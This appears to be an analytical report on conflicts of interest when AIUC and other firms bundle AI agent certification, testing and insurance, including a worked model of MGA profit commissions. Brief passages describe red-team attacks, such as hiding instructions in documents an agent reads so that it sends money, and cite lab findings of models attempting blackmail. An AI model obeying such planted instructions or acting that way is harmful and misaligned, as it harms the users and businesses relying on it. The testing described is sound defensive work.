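# Incentive conflicts when certifiers, insurers and vendors bundle AI assurance

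## What is bundled in AI assurance, and who sells it

AI assurance means checking an AI system against stated requirements, so that people who did not build it have some reason to rely on it. Much of the new demand concerns AI agents, programs that take a goal and choose the steps towards it themselves. They answer customers' calls, issue refunds, or write and run code. In the last few years some firms have begun to sell the check together with insurance against the agent's mistakes. This is a form of bundled assurance, in which one firm, or a group tied by contract, supplies two or more of these: the standard, the testing, the certificate, the insurance and the agent itself. Bundling could reward real safety, but it could also produce certificates that suit whoever pays for them.

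In February 2026 ElevenLabs, a maker of AI voices, became the first company to hold an insurance policy tied to AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, as Insurtech Insights reported in *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks, and the policy covers what the agents do once customers have deployed them. A retailer that uses an ElevenLabs voice agent for customer service therefore gets an agent that comes with a certificate and an insurance policy.

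ElevenLabs bought both its certificate and its insurance from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that had raised $15 million when it launched in July 2025, according to VentureBeat. AIUC wrote the standard, ran the tests, issued the certificate and supplied the insurance. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Gregory Allen describes this arrangement as verification "purchased voluntarily because it unlocks insurance". The retailer that relies on the certificate hired only ElevenLabs, and the people who call the retailer hired neither company.

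### The roles

A standard owner writes the requirements and decides when they change. An auditor examines a company's policies, records and controls, while a tester tries to make the agent itself misbehave. The certifier reviews both sets of findings and decides whether to issue the certificate. AIUC described how it divides this work in *Response to Consultation*, its July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. According to the submission, outside auditors assess the controls, while AIUC carries out recurring technical evaluations and issues the certificate after reviewing the material.

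Those outside auditors are established firms. Schellman (2026) announced in February that it was the first of them. Its job is to collect audit evidence and write reports. The British standards body BSI offers the audit of operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The accounting firm Sensiba has provisional approval while an observed audit is under way.

Accreditation is the approval of an auditor or certifier by a body that checks its competence and impartiality. Schellman cites an accreditation from ANAB, an American accreditation body, and BSI cites three, from ANAB and its Dutch and British counterparts. All four are for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how an organisation manages AI. They are good evidence of the two firms' general competence, but they do not mean that a national accreditation body backs AIUC-1. A buyer who sees "accredited auditor"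 on an AIUC-1 announcement could easily think that one does.

On the insurance side, the carrier is the licensed insurer that issues the policy and pays the claims. A managing general agent (MGA) designs, prices and sells policies for a carrier without bearing most of the risk. Many carriers in this market operate at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of investors called syndicates take on risks. A Lloyd's coverholder is a firm authorized to write policies on the syndicates' behalf.

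The remaining parties are the vendor, who sells the agent; the buyer, who uses it; and the injured third party, who may never have heard of either. Armilla, which sells AI insurance, gives an example in *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* in which a retailer's chatbot quotes a refund policy that the retailer does not offer, and customers bring a class action for the promised money. The policy would pay the settlement and agreed defence costs, above the deductible and up to the limit. Certificates are meant to protect people like these customers, but no one in the chain is accountable to them until they sue.

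### Who fills which role

| Arrangement | Standard | Checks on the AI | Certificate | Seller of the policy | Carrier | Policyholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 with insurance | AIUC | AIUC tests; Schellman, BSI and others audit | AIUC | AIUC | Lloyd's underwriters in Lovable's case | Vendors such as ElevenLabs |
| Armilla | None named | Technical review for Armilla's underwriters | Included with each policy as of January 2026; issuer not named | Armilla, as MGA | Chaucer, AXIS Capital, Convex | Vendors and companies that use AI |
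| Munich Re's aiSure | A performance target agreed for each model | Munich Re | None named | Munich Re | Munich Re group | Vendors and companies that use AI |
| Mosaic with aiSure | Performance failures defined in the policy | Munich Re's aiSure method | None named | Mosaic | Mosaic underwrites, in partnership with Munich Re | AI developers and vendors |
| Cowbell's agent policy | None named | None named | None named | Cowbell | None named | Small and medium-sized firms |

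AIUC holds more of these roles than anyone else, but its policies rely on outside capital. They cover up to $50 million in losses and are backed by what the company calls "the world's most trusted insurers", according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reported that Lovable had become the first coding-agent platform with the certificate, which came with Lloyd's underwriting.

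Armilla evaluated AI systems before it moved into insurance. According to Reuters (2025), it was still an evaluation company in 2023, when it joined the Lloyd's programme for start-ups and, late in the year, began selling performance guarantees backed by insurers' capital. It is now an MGA and coverholder, the first that deals only in AI liability, according to the Lloyd's page *Armilla AI*. Its limits are $25 million per customer and $5 million per model. When it announced the higher limit, Armilla AI (2026) promised "independent AI system certification" with each policy, without naming a separate certifier. Its home page now describes a technical review that its underwriters use to set the price.

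"Underwriter's review" and "certificate" may be two names for the same work, but they suggest different readers. An underwriter's review informs the people who bear the cost if it is sloppy. A certificate goes to buyers, who can't see how careful the review was.

Munich Re, a German reinsurer that has covered AI performance since 2018, both evaluates AI models and insures them. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it examines how the developer built the model, estimates from past performance how often the model will fall short, and bases the premium on the result. Insurer and customer agree on an accuracy or error rate, and the policy pays when the model does worse. One version lets vendors guarantee their product to customers, and another protects companies against failures of the AI they use themselves. Munich Re names its subsidiary Great Lakes Insurance SE as the carrier behind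 a compliance-monitoring product. In Munich Re's partnership with Mosaic, Mosaic underwrites and markets up to 15 million in cover (in euros or US or Canadian dollars), and the evaluation uses Munich Re's method, according to Mixides (2026), in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*.

Cowbell, a cyber insurer, offers the closest product to AI insurance sold on its own. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) reported the launch in November. "Standalone" means the policy is separate from a company's cyber and general liability policies. The label alone doesn't establish what Cowbell asks to see before insuring an agent, but the product is primarily an insurance policy, whereas AIUC's starts with a standard.

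### Why anyone wants the bundle

Most business insurance policies in force were written before generative AI spread, and they neither name nor exclude it. Insurers call this silent cover. Affirmative cover explicitly includes AI failures.

Carriers are now adding AI exclusions to policies that were silent on AI. In 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American carriers, introduced templates for excluding generative AI. The one for commercial general liability policies took effect on January 1, 2026. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites a report in The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. S&P Global, citing the Financial Times, lists AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American among the carriers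 that sought exclusions. Berkley's proposed wording bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because the plaintiff's complaint mentions AI. In July 2026 the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions specifically for AI agents.

It is harder to say how much cover insurers have removed. An approved filing gives the carrier the option to remove cover, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. The 80 percent figure therefore measures how readily regulators grant that option. CSIS also reproduces a grid from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, that sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight lines of corporate insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. A company needs only one of its policies to cover a given loss, so that count makes the gap in cover look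 worse than it is. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance-law scholars whom CSIS cites as dissenters, think the worry about insurability will prove exaggerated, and point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims. Even if they are right, a buyer whose renewal is coming up has reason to want written confirmation of whether its policies cover AI losses.

Buyers also have trouble judging an agent for themselves. According to Sensiba, security teams must approve systems that behave differently on every run, hold credentials and act on instructions from untrusted sources. Fin, which sells a customer-service agent, lists the dangers for prospective customers in its *AIUC-1 Certification*: leaks of personal data, invented answers, hidden instructions that hijack the agent, and failure to hand a caller over to a human. A buyer can try out a few hundred conversations but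 can't easily rerun thousands of attacks every time the vendor changes the underlying model. If the agent fails, the contract with the model's developer typically caps what the buyer can recover.

All these descriptions come from firms with something to sell, and some claim more than a careful buyer should accept. Insurance pays for a failure but does not prevent it, yet Munich Re asks why anyone would run a lengthy trial "when the outcome is insured". AIUC was more cautious in its submission to the Financial Stability Board, where it wrote that a provider's certificate does not show that a particular customer has set up the agent properly, and that reliance on a handful of assurance firms could create "correlated false confidence".

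According to CSIS, the central problem is that insurance carriers do not know which models a customer uses, what it uses them for, or whether the safeguards listed on its application form exist. The Lloyd's Market Association heard much the same in a 2025 survey of 144 market participants. Their answers rested mostly on opinion because insurers collect little data on AI use.

CSIS treats this problem as part of a wider difficulty in insuring AI. Insurers judge new risks by nine criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982, and the Geneva Association found in 2025 that generative AI fails three and strains five more. CSIS lists the three failed criteria inconsistently, but both of its lists include information asymmetry, meaning that the customer knows more than the insurer, and maximum possible loss. Maximum possible loss is a problem because thousands of companies run the same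 few models, so a single defect could produce thousands of claims at once. A certificate can help with information asymmetry but does very little about maximum possible loss, since a thousand certified agents that share a flawed model will still fail together.

CSIS ranks information as the most fundamental failure and recommends government-licensed private verifiers to fix it. Fathom, the nonprofit that devised that scheme, paid for the research, so the ranking deserves some caution, though the Lloyd's survey supports the underlying fact.

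### Two predictions

Insurers face two old problems when they cannot see how risky a customer's AI agent is or how carefully the customer manages it. Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will bear the loss. An insured company may stop reading its agent's logs or put off a fix. Adverse selection means that an offer tends to attract riskier customers when the seller cannot tell them from safer ones. If every agent costs the same to insure, the owners of the riskiest agents get the best deal, their claims push the price up, and careful companies drop out.

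An outside check would ease both, but somebody has to pay for it. Under an issuer-pays model, the party being graded pays the grader. The name comes from credit ratings, where companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them and can switch to a more lenient one. Gabriel Weil, whose objection CSIS discusses, argues that AI developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will shop around in the same way.

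AIUC's founder, Rune Kvist, expects insurance to have the opposite effect. Drivers get better rates for airbags and anti-lock brakes, he told Fortune (2025), and agents that pass the AIUC-1 audit could get better terms too. Better terms might lead a vendor to improve its agent, but they give the certifier a reason to stay strict only if it loses money when an agent it passed goes wrong. So the first prediction is that insurance makes the certifier pay for leniency through claims on agents it passed carelessly.

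The rival prediction is that fees from vendors make leniency profitable. A certifier that refuses a certificate loses an immediate fee and perhaps an insurance sale, and may send the vendor to a competitor. Any claims would come later, and someone else may pay most of them.

CSIS answers Weil partly by noting that an insurer who relies on a verifier still risks its own money on the policy. That is true of the carrier, but in a bundle the firm that grants the certificate may not be the carrier. Munich Re risks its own money on the models it assesses, and it names no certificate among its products. Armilla sells policies on which Chaucer, AXIS Capital and Convex carry the risk. AIUC issues the certificate and relies on other insurers' capital, so how much of a loss AIUC bears depends on its contracts with them.

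If the first prediction is right, certifiers with money at risk should turn weak applicants away and tighten their standards after bad claims, even if they lose customers. If the second is right, standards should loosen as certifiers compete for vendors, and certified agents should do about as much damage as similar agents without a certificate.

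## How an AI agent gets certified and insured under AIUC-1

AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, by Stan's count in August 2026. They fall under six headings: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Speaking to Fortune, Kvist compared the standard to SOC 2, an audit report on data security that large companies routinely ask software suppliers for. A start-up without one can lose a sale before anyone looks at its product. AIUC would like buyers to ask for AIUC-1 in the same way.

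The process has changed since the launch. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that in July 2025 AIUC tested agents against its own standard and presented the results as independent audits. Outside firms now do part of that work, and AIUC described the current division of labour for the Financial Stability Board in July 2026. The fullest account of prices and commercial terms is older and comes from *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a November 2025 interview with Kvist and his co-founder Rajiv Dattani on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The host, Nathan Labenz, told listeners that he had invested in AIUC's first funding round, but he still asked some good questions, including one about credit ratings.

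Suppose a three-person company sells a customer-service agent that can issue refunds, and a large retailer won't buy it without an AIUC-1 certificate. The vendor pays for the certification and for any insurance it adds. Several parties make the certification and insurance decisions, and most of them would gain something from being lenient.

| Step | Who decides | What a lenient decision would earn |
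|---|---|---|
| Gap analysis | AIUC | A signed contract |
| Scope | The vendor | An easier test for the vendor |
| Evidence | An auditor chosen by the vendor | The next audit |
| Attack tests | AIUC | Less friction with a paying customer |
| Certificate | AIUC | A customer kept, and perhaps an insurance sale |
| Quarterly retests | AIUC | A better chance of renewal |
| Annual renewal | The vendor | Another year of fees for AIUC and the auditor |
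| Insurance | AIUC and the carrier | Commission for AIUC and premium for the carrier, before any claims arrive |

### Gap analysis, contract and scope

Before anyone signs a contract, AIUC compares the vendor with the standard, first from public material and then requirement by requirement. Kvist said AIUC can do this within 24 hours. AIUC then estimates how much work the vendor faces and quotes a price. Labenz guessed that prices start in five figures and run into six, and Kvist called the range broadly correct. That exchange took place before Schellman became the first outside auditor, so a vendor's total bill may be different now.

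The price rises with the number of things that could go wrong in the product. It also rises with the size of the vendor, partly because, as Kvist pointed out, a bigger company tends to earn more from having the certificate. This is ordinary commercial pricing, but it means AIUC would lose far more money by refusing to certify a large vendor than by turning away the three-person company.

The next step is to set the certificate's scope, meaning which agent it covers and with which tools and data. According to Sensiba, an engagement starts by defining the product, naming the people responsible and reviewing the system's architecture. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about compliance certificates for years, considers it a weakness that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent" (*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*). The vendor therefore decides what counts as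 an agent and which one to submit. The refund company could submit a version that only looks up orders, then show the certificate to a retailer that is buying the version with access to payments. The retailer could wrongly believe that its version was certified, even if the company said nothing false.

AIUC could fix this with definitions it has already proposed. Its submission to the Financial Stability Board defines an AI agent and, separately, the "agentic system" around it, which includes the models, prompts, memory, tools, permissions and points of human approval. Requiring every certificate to list those components for the agent it covers would answer most of Zeltser's objection. Until then, buyers can follow his advice to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to distrust a report that refers only to "the agent".

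### Evidence from the auditor

The vendor picks an auditor that AIUC has accredited. According to Sensiba, the auditor has to review production code, configuration and logs, which is more demanding than reading policy documents.

AIUC gave the Financial Stability Board an example that fits the refund agent. The risk is that the agent attempts an unauthorized refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The auditor would look for a configuration that restricts the agent to approved tools, limits on the rate or value of transactions, and records of each call the agent makes. AIUC's example lists human approval of sensitive actions as a supplemental control, so a vendor can apparently meet the core requirements while its agent pays small refunds without human approval. That seems reasonable for a $20 refund, but the retailer should ask whether a person would approve a $20,000 one.

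Zeltser's second objection concerns the choice of auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and he says that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. An AIUC-1 auditor that asks for six months of logs may lose next year's work to one that accepts a screenshot. Schellman answers that it acts only as an independent assessor, never as a consultant, and that its conclusions are free of conflicts of interest. But its announcement of the partnership with AIUC listed "certification guidance" among its services, and Sensiba says that vendors work with their auditor to identify gaps. Explaining what a requirement means is harmless, but a conflict arises when an auditor tells a client how to satisfy a requirement and then reports that the client has satisfied it.

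AIUC is responsible for disciplining careless AIUC-1 auditors. Zeltser observes that AIUC itself accredits these auditors, whereas the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants governs SOC 2. One real advantage of this arrangement is that AIUC sees both the auditor's report and its own test results, so it can notice when they disagree. It would still have to act on the disagreement, and it may be reluctant to discipline an auditor that sends it a steady flow of vendors.

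How easily a vendor can fail also depends on what the standard requires. Kvist told Labenz that AIUC-1 is largely about disclosure and does not specify exactly what a vendor should do, because a hospital and a retailer tolerate different risks. Zeltser adds that documents alone can be enough for some requirements under safety and society, which call for judgement. Two certified agents may therefore perform very differently. A buyer can tell them apart by reading the full report, but not by seeing the badge on a website. Dattani said that large companies do ask vendors for the report.

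### Attack tests and repairs

AIUC does the adversarial testing itself. It keeps a database of incidents that includes public failures, such as the Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, and laboratory findings, such as models that tried to blackmail a user. It uses these incidents to build a list of harms and a list of ways to cause them, then attacks the agent with combinations of the two. A tester might pose as an angry customer, or hide an instruction in a document the agent will read, to see whether the agent sends money it shouldn't.

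Kvist said some kinds of attack succeed up to 25 percent of the time in the first round of testing. AIUC then helps the vendor add safeguards, such as a filter that checks answers against source documents, and tests again. He said the failure rate often drops by 90 percent. At the upper end, that would cut successful attacks from 250 to 25 per 1,000 attempts.

This figure is the best evidence in the interview that certification makes agents safer, but it comes from a supplier reporting on its own product. It also measures improvement against attacks that the vendor has had a chance to study. Labenz brought up *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper co-written by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, which found that skilled human attackers got past practically every defence they faced, including defences that had stopped a fixed list of attacks. Kvist did not dispute this. He said that when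 to stop testing is a judgement call, which the market settles through the level of assurance people want and are willing to pay for. Most security testing works this way, but the vendor pays for the testing and needs only as much as its buyers insist on.

AIUC helps some customers much more than others. Its largest customer at the time had thousands of employees and spent only a few hours on the process. The smallest had two or three employees when the work began, and Dattani said AIUC worked with it much more closely, implementing the security measures the standard requires and fixing faults the tests had found.

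This help may be the most valuable thing AIUC does for the people whose data the small company handles, because a list of 40 faults doesn't make them safer unless the company's three programmers can fix those faults. But AIUC then judges an agent it has helped to repair. An assessor who recommended a filter will be reluctant to conclude that it was a poor choice, and refusing certification after weeks of joint work would look like AIUC's failure as well as the vendor's. Impartiality standards for certifiers address this kind of self-review. Outside auditors reduce the problem for the controls they examine, but AIUC still runs the technical tests.

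### The certificate

The full audit comes at the end, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that contributed to AIUC-1. AIUC then decides whether to issue a certificate. By that point the vendor has had its gap analysis and often several rounds of repairs, so a company that would have failed has probably dropped out or postponed the work. The number of formal refusals, if low, would therefore be a poor measure of how strict AIUC is. It would help to know how many vendors begin the process, how many finish, and what failure rates remain when they do.

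Neither founder gave Labenz those numbers or mentioned an applicant that AIUC had turned away. Besides ElevenLabs and Lovable, the known certificate holders include Intercom, which makes the Fin agent, and several companies in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry. The *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath* (2026), dated February 26, covers an automation software company. The *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* covers a customer-service agent, and the *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* covers a sales-coaching product. That makes at least six certificate holders. Such entries don't show which applicants failed, and a certificate that AIUC had withdrawn would be easy to miss unless the registry kept the old entry and marked it.

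Some certificate holders helped write the standard. Intercom describes itself as a founding technical contributor, and Kvist named Ada and the coding-agent company Cognition as contributors. Involving the people who build agents makes sense because they know which safeguards work, but they also know which requirements their own products would fail.

Buyers also advise on the standard through the AIUC-1 Consortium, though AIUC decides what goes into it. The group started in November 2025 with more than 50 members, according to Intercom, and Sensiba now counts more than 250 security leaders from Fortune 500 companies. Dattani named JPMorgan Chase among the institutions involved. A bank that plans to give agents access to its customers' accounts wants a demanding standard, and a group of such buyers could embarrass AIUC if it weakened the requirements. That may be a stronger check than anything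 in the insurance contract.

Kvist said that most topics caused little argument. The disputed ones were harms to society at large, such as a product helping someone mount a much bigger cyberattack. Individual buyers cared less about these, but AIUC included some anyway, making the standard stricter than its customers were asking for. Its reason was commercial, since a single disaster could set back the whole industry.

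### Retests and renewal

A certificate lasts one year. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, and the vendor must repeat the full audit to renew. Security certification normally involves an annual audit, but AI products change fast enough to need quarterly testing.

Agents may change more often than the quarterly tests take place. AIUC gave the Financial Stability Board a long list of changes that should prompt a review of an agent, including a new model version, an edited system prompt, a new tool, and higher transaction limits. The refund company could make all four in an afternoon, and the altered agent might then run for almost three months before AIUC's next round of test attacks. The logical remedy is to retest after changes as well as on a schedule, as AIUC recommended to financial institutions.

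The founders did not explain what happens when a certified agent fails a quarterly test. Suspending the certificate would protect buyers but anger a customer who decides each year whether to pay again. Zeltser warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and tells buyers to ask for evidence from the latest retest.

The standard also changes every quarter. UiPath's listing refers to version 1.0, and AIUC released a newer version on July 15, 2026. Lovable announced its certificate a few weeks later, and the requirements Stan describes in that case suit a coding agent. They cover how the agent stores passwords and keys, whether the code it writes is secure by default, and whether it runs code in an isolated environment. Because a customer-service bot and a coding agent can fail in very different ways, a buyer should check which version and requirements a certificate is based on.

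### The insurance policy

Certification is supposed to make insurance possible by giving carriers a basis for pricing. Claims data on AI agents is scarce, and Dattani argued that attack tests can stand in for it. A carrier already knows roughly what a data leak or a lawsuit costs. If the tests show how often an agent leaks data, the carrier can combine that rate with the cost to price the risk.

An insurer needs experience of real claims, not just test results, to set the right price, because losses also depend on how many people try to exploit the agent. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 2 percent of attempts to extract an undeserved refund from the refund agent succeed, and that each success costs $80. The expected loss is $16,000 a year with 10,000 attempts and $160,000 with 100,000. Tests supply the 2 percent but not the number of attempts, which could jump in a week if a working trick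 spreads online. Test results can still rank agents from safer to riskier, which is enough to give the better ones a discount.

Dattani also described a simpler kind of insurance, called parametric cover. The insurer and customer agree in advance on an event and a sum, and the policy pays that sum if the event happens, without a long dispute over the size of the loss.

ElevenLabs (2026) announced its insurance policy on February 11 and said that its platform powers more than three million voice agents. Kvist, quoted by Insurtech Insights, said that ElevenLabs was the first company to prove that the model works at scale. Proving that would take a few years of claims data, since a new policy shows only that an insurer was willing to sell it.

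Public accounts of that policy leave out most of what a buyer would want to know. Insurtech Insights refers to "leading insurers" without naming one, and gives no limit, deductible or list of exclusions. Stan says the cover for Lovable comes through Lloyd's of London, but that doesn't identify the syndicate that would pay. It also isn't always clear who holds the cover. Insurance Journal says AIUC offers it to vendors and their customers, while Stan writes that the customers of a certified agent are insured. Before assuming it can claim directly, a retailer should ask to see that the policy names it or a category that plainly includes it.

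Stan also writes that the certifying body "underwrites the risk", which in insurance can mean either assessing and pricing a risk or bearing it. Dattani told Labenz that AIUC would become a managing general agent and leave the risk with established insurers. He explained that large insurers can spread AI losses across many other kinds of business, and that AIUC would rather concentrate on AI. The plan seems to have gone ahead, since Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* lists AIUC among three Lloyd's coverholders that have launched AI liability products.

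The carrier therefore depends on AIUC for customers and for much of the information about how risky they are. If AIUC passes a weak agent, the carrier will probably charge too little to insure it, so it has good reason to inspect AIUC's work. It can also ask for raw test results that a retailer might never see.

### The conflict of interest and the founders' reply

Zack Korman, a security researcher, has made the broadest objection. According to Zeltser, Korman argues that a firm that writes the framework, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance has a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser calls these incentives the most consequential of his three concerns. He thinks the closest precedent is the credit rating agencies, whose issuer-pays model contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Zeltser's concern is with the incentives, and he doesn't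 point to any certificate that AIUC should have refused. He still tells buyers to treat an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that someone tested the controls.

Labenz raised the same precedent and asked the founders how AIUC would avoid a race to the bottom. Kvist replied that Moody's had nothing at stake except its reputation, whereas insurance "gives us the skin in the game to not just lower the standards". He cited Underwriters Laboratories, the product-safety tester that insurers funded, as a case where this worked. Dattani said insurers would pay AIUC according to their profit on the policies, so after large losses AIUC would receive much less, or nothing. Kvist added that if the agents AIUC certified kept producing claims, insurers would stop working with it and it would go out of business.

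The threat of losing its carriers is serious for a young company that has built its whole offer around insurance, but the argument is weaker for vendors that buy only a certificate. Dattani has said that almost every valuable use of AI needs outside testing but that low-risk uses may not need insurance. When a vendor takes the certificate alone, AIUC collects a fee and has no policy on which it could lose money. The same was true of everyone AIUC was assessing in November 2025, three months before the ElevenLabs policy went live.

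Dattani also said that insurers do not want requirements to be too onerous, because they grow by selling more policies. He saw this as an advantage of the model, which he presented as a middle course between voluntary promises and heavy regulation. This incentive does guard against pointless requirements, but it also means that insurers want the level of strictness that maximizes their profit, which could be lower than the people who talk to the agents would choose.

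AIUC's investors want growth too. Its first round included the investor Nat Friedman and, according to Insurance Journal, the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. In September 2026 Neely (2026), an adviser on AI governance, reported in *AIUC $40m* that the company had raised $40 million, citing an interview with Kvist on the Latent Space podcast. Neely doesn't say whether that sum includes the earlier $15 million. New capital can make a certifier more independent, since it can afford to lose a customer. But it also adds pressure to grow, and the quickest way for AIUC to grow is to certify more agents.

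AIUC has been open about part of this. It told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in the adoption of third-party assurance, and that institutions should be free to use equivalent methods from others. It also asked that assessors be transparent about their independence and conflicts of interest. Its statement of interest does not mention insurance, although the company's full name includes the word "Underwriting".

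Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* says that AIUC earns a commission and a contingent commission on a carrier's policies. Mindgard sells AI testing tools and gives no percentages, but its description fits what Dattani said and matches the usual terms for a managing general agent. An ordinary commission grows with every policy sold. The contingent part, often called a profit commission, rises when claims are low and falls when they are high, so it is the part that would cost AIUC money for passing a bad agent. Dattani did not say how large the contingent commission would be compared with the ordinary commission, or with the certification fees that vendors pay whether or not their agents cause a claim.

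## When a share in losses keeps a certifier strict

A profit commission can make a certifier strict only if it is large compared with what the certifier earns regardless of claims. AIUC has not published its terms, but ordinary insurance contracts show how such commissions tend to work, and simple arithmetic shows how much stricter they make a certifier.

### How managing general agents are paid

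According to the law firm Mayer Brown, a managing general agent (MGA) may handle claims as well as design and sell policies. Its pay does not always include a share of the profit.

TWFG's *Amended Managing General Agency and Claims Administration Agreement* (2022) has no profit share in its pay schedule. The agency sells homeowners' policies in Texas and keeps 18 percent of the premium every month. It refunds its commission if a customer cancels, but not for filing a claim. The rate may not reflect hard bargaining, since the same man signed for both the agency and the carrier. The agency also pays its own expenses out of the commission, so not all of it is profit.

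*Basics of Reinsurance Pricing* (Clark, 1996), a study note for actuaries, gives the clearest worked example of a profit share. It concerns deals between insurers and reinsurers, but the mechanism is the same. Out of every $100 of premium, $55 goes to claims, $25 to ordinary commission and $10 to a margin for the reinsurer's expenses. The remaining $10 is profit, and the reinsurer returns half of it, $5, to the insurer as profit commission. Clark chose these numbers to illustrate the method, so they are weak evidence of what managing general agents (MGAs) typically earn. In this example, though, ordinary commission is five times the profit commission even in a profitable year.

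Clark also describes a sliding scale, in which the ordinary commission depends on claims. In the example, the commission is 45 percent of premium when claims are very low, falls to 25 percent once claims reach 65 percent of premium, and stays there however high claims go. A profit commission also has a floor, since it can't fall below zero.

### One decision in numbers

Suppose an MGA that also issues certificates has tested an agent, and the agent falls short. The vendor will buy insurance if it gets the certificate and will walk away if it doesn't. Let F be the certificate fee, P the premium, c the ordinary commission rate, s the MGA's share of profit, and L the claims the carrier should expect to pay on this agent over the year. By passing the agent, the MGA gains:

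F + cP + s(P − cP − L)

If an MGA receives a fee of $80,000, which is within the range AIUC's founders described, and a 15 percent commission on a $200,000 premium, it collects $110,000. A 20 percent profit share adds a fifth of whatever remains of the other $170,000 after claims, or subtracts a fifth of any shortfall. The MGA's expected total is $144,000 minus a fifth of expected claims, so it gains by passing the agent until expected claims reach $720,000.

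The carrier breaks even at a much lower L than the MGA. It has $170,000 left after paying the ordinary commission, so it loses money on this client once L exceeds that. A certifier that carried the whole risk itself would collect the fee and the full premium, and would stop certifying once L exceeded $280,000. The MGA profits from certifying any agent with expected claims between $170,000 and $720,000, even though the certificate costs its carrier money.

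The MGA's break-even point is (1 − c)P + (F + cP)/s. The first term is the carrier's break-even point, and the second is the extra leniency from the MGA's guaranteed income. With a 20 percent profit share, every guaranteed dollar raises the MGA's break-even point by five dollars of expected claims. Raising the share to 50 percent, as in Clark's example, lowers the break-even point to $390,000, and also deducting Clark's 10 percent margin lowers it to $370,000.

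These figures can overstate the pressure on the MGA to certify, because they assume that it loses the fee by refusing. Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that AIUC's customers commit for a year. If a vendor owes the fee even when its agent fails, the fee no longer affects the decision and the break-even point falls to $320,000. If a vendor repairs its agent and comes back, refusing only delays the MGA's income. But a vendor that fails and gives up won't pay for a second year, so the MGA still has some incentive to certify.

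### Where the incentive fails

A profit share has no effect when the vendor buys only a certificate, and it can stop working for insured vendors too. Carriers normally calculate it on the whole book of policies an MGA has sold for them. At the $720,000 break-even point, the weak agent costs the book $550,000 more than it brings in. The MGA bears its full 20 percent share of that loss only if its other clients have produced at least $550,000 in profit. If each of them pays the same premium and has $100,000 in claims, the MGA needs eight good clients to produce that profit. An MGA whose book is already in loss has no profit commission left to lose, so it gains $110,000 by passing any agent.

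Some contracts carry a deficit forward and count it against later profits, so the MGA eventually pays as long as it stays with the same carrier. But if the deficit is so large that the MGA sees no chance of a profit commission for years, the commission gives it little reason to limit losses.

Because of the floor, a profit commission is least effective against rare, very large losses, which are the ones that worry AI insurers most. Suppose the rest of the book earns $1 million in profit, which pays the MGA a $200,000 profit commission. The weak agent has a one-in-twenty chance of causing a $10 million claim and otherwise causes none. Its expected claims are $500,000, almost three times the carrier's break-even point. If the disaster doesn't happen, the MGA is $144,000 better off for passing the agent. If it does, the MGA loses its profit commission but keeps $110,000 in fee and ordinary commission,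 so it is only $90,000 worse off. On average, the MGA gains about $132,000 and the carrier loses about $352,000.

Slow claims weaken the incentive further. A lawsuit over an agent's conduct could take years, while commission may arrive monthly. If the carrier pays the profit share early and never asks for it back, later claims cost the MGA nothing. If the carrier adjusts the payment for those claims after three years, and the MGA discounts future money at 10 percent a year, the break-even point rises from $720,000 to about $958,000.

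Policy limits matter because L includes only what the policy pays. With an annual limit of $500,000, the MGA gains at least $44,000 by passing an agent, however dangerous the agent is. With a $1 million limit, the MGA would expect to lose money only if a single claim for the full amount were more than 72 percent likely. The vendor or its victims would bear any harm above the limit.

Kvist's best argument is that carriers would drop AIUC after large losses, a risk that the commission formula doesn't include. Suppose the MGA's future income is worth $5 million today, and passing an agent with $300,000 in expected claims earns it $84,000. If passing the agent raises the chance of losing its carrier by two percentage points, that costs the MGA $100,000 on average, so it should refuse. For an MGA with good prospects, the threat of losing its carrier can easily matter more than the profit share.

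Carriers do seem willing to use it. Mixides (2026), in *AM Best sees shift towards underwriting discipline as delegated authority market expands*, reports that the credit rating agency AM Best found insurers had become more selective about which MGAs they back and were watching them more closely. Intelligent Insurer's *Carriers tighten screws on MGAs, but double digit growth rolls on* (2026) reports that some carriers have pulled back. But premiums written through MGAs and similar firms rose from $92.3 billion in 2024 to $108.7 billion in 2025, so an MGA that loses one carrier may well find another.

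The threat also depends on the carrier having money at risk. Under a fronting agreement, a carrier issues the policy for a fee and passes most of the risk to reinsurers. Lion Specialty's insurance newsletter *A fronting fee that pays in every market* contrasts the carrier's steady fee with an MGA's income, which depends on underwriting results. A fronting carrier has less reason to drop an MGA that brings in a lot of business, though its reinsurers may insist on it. Anyone relying on the founders' argument should therefore check who ultimately pays the claims.

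### Terms that make the certifier stricter

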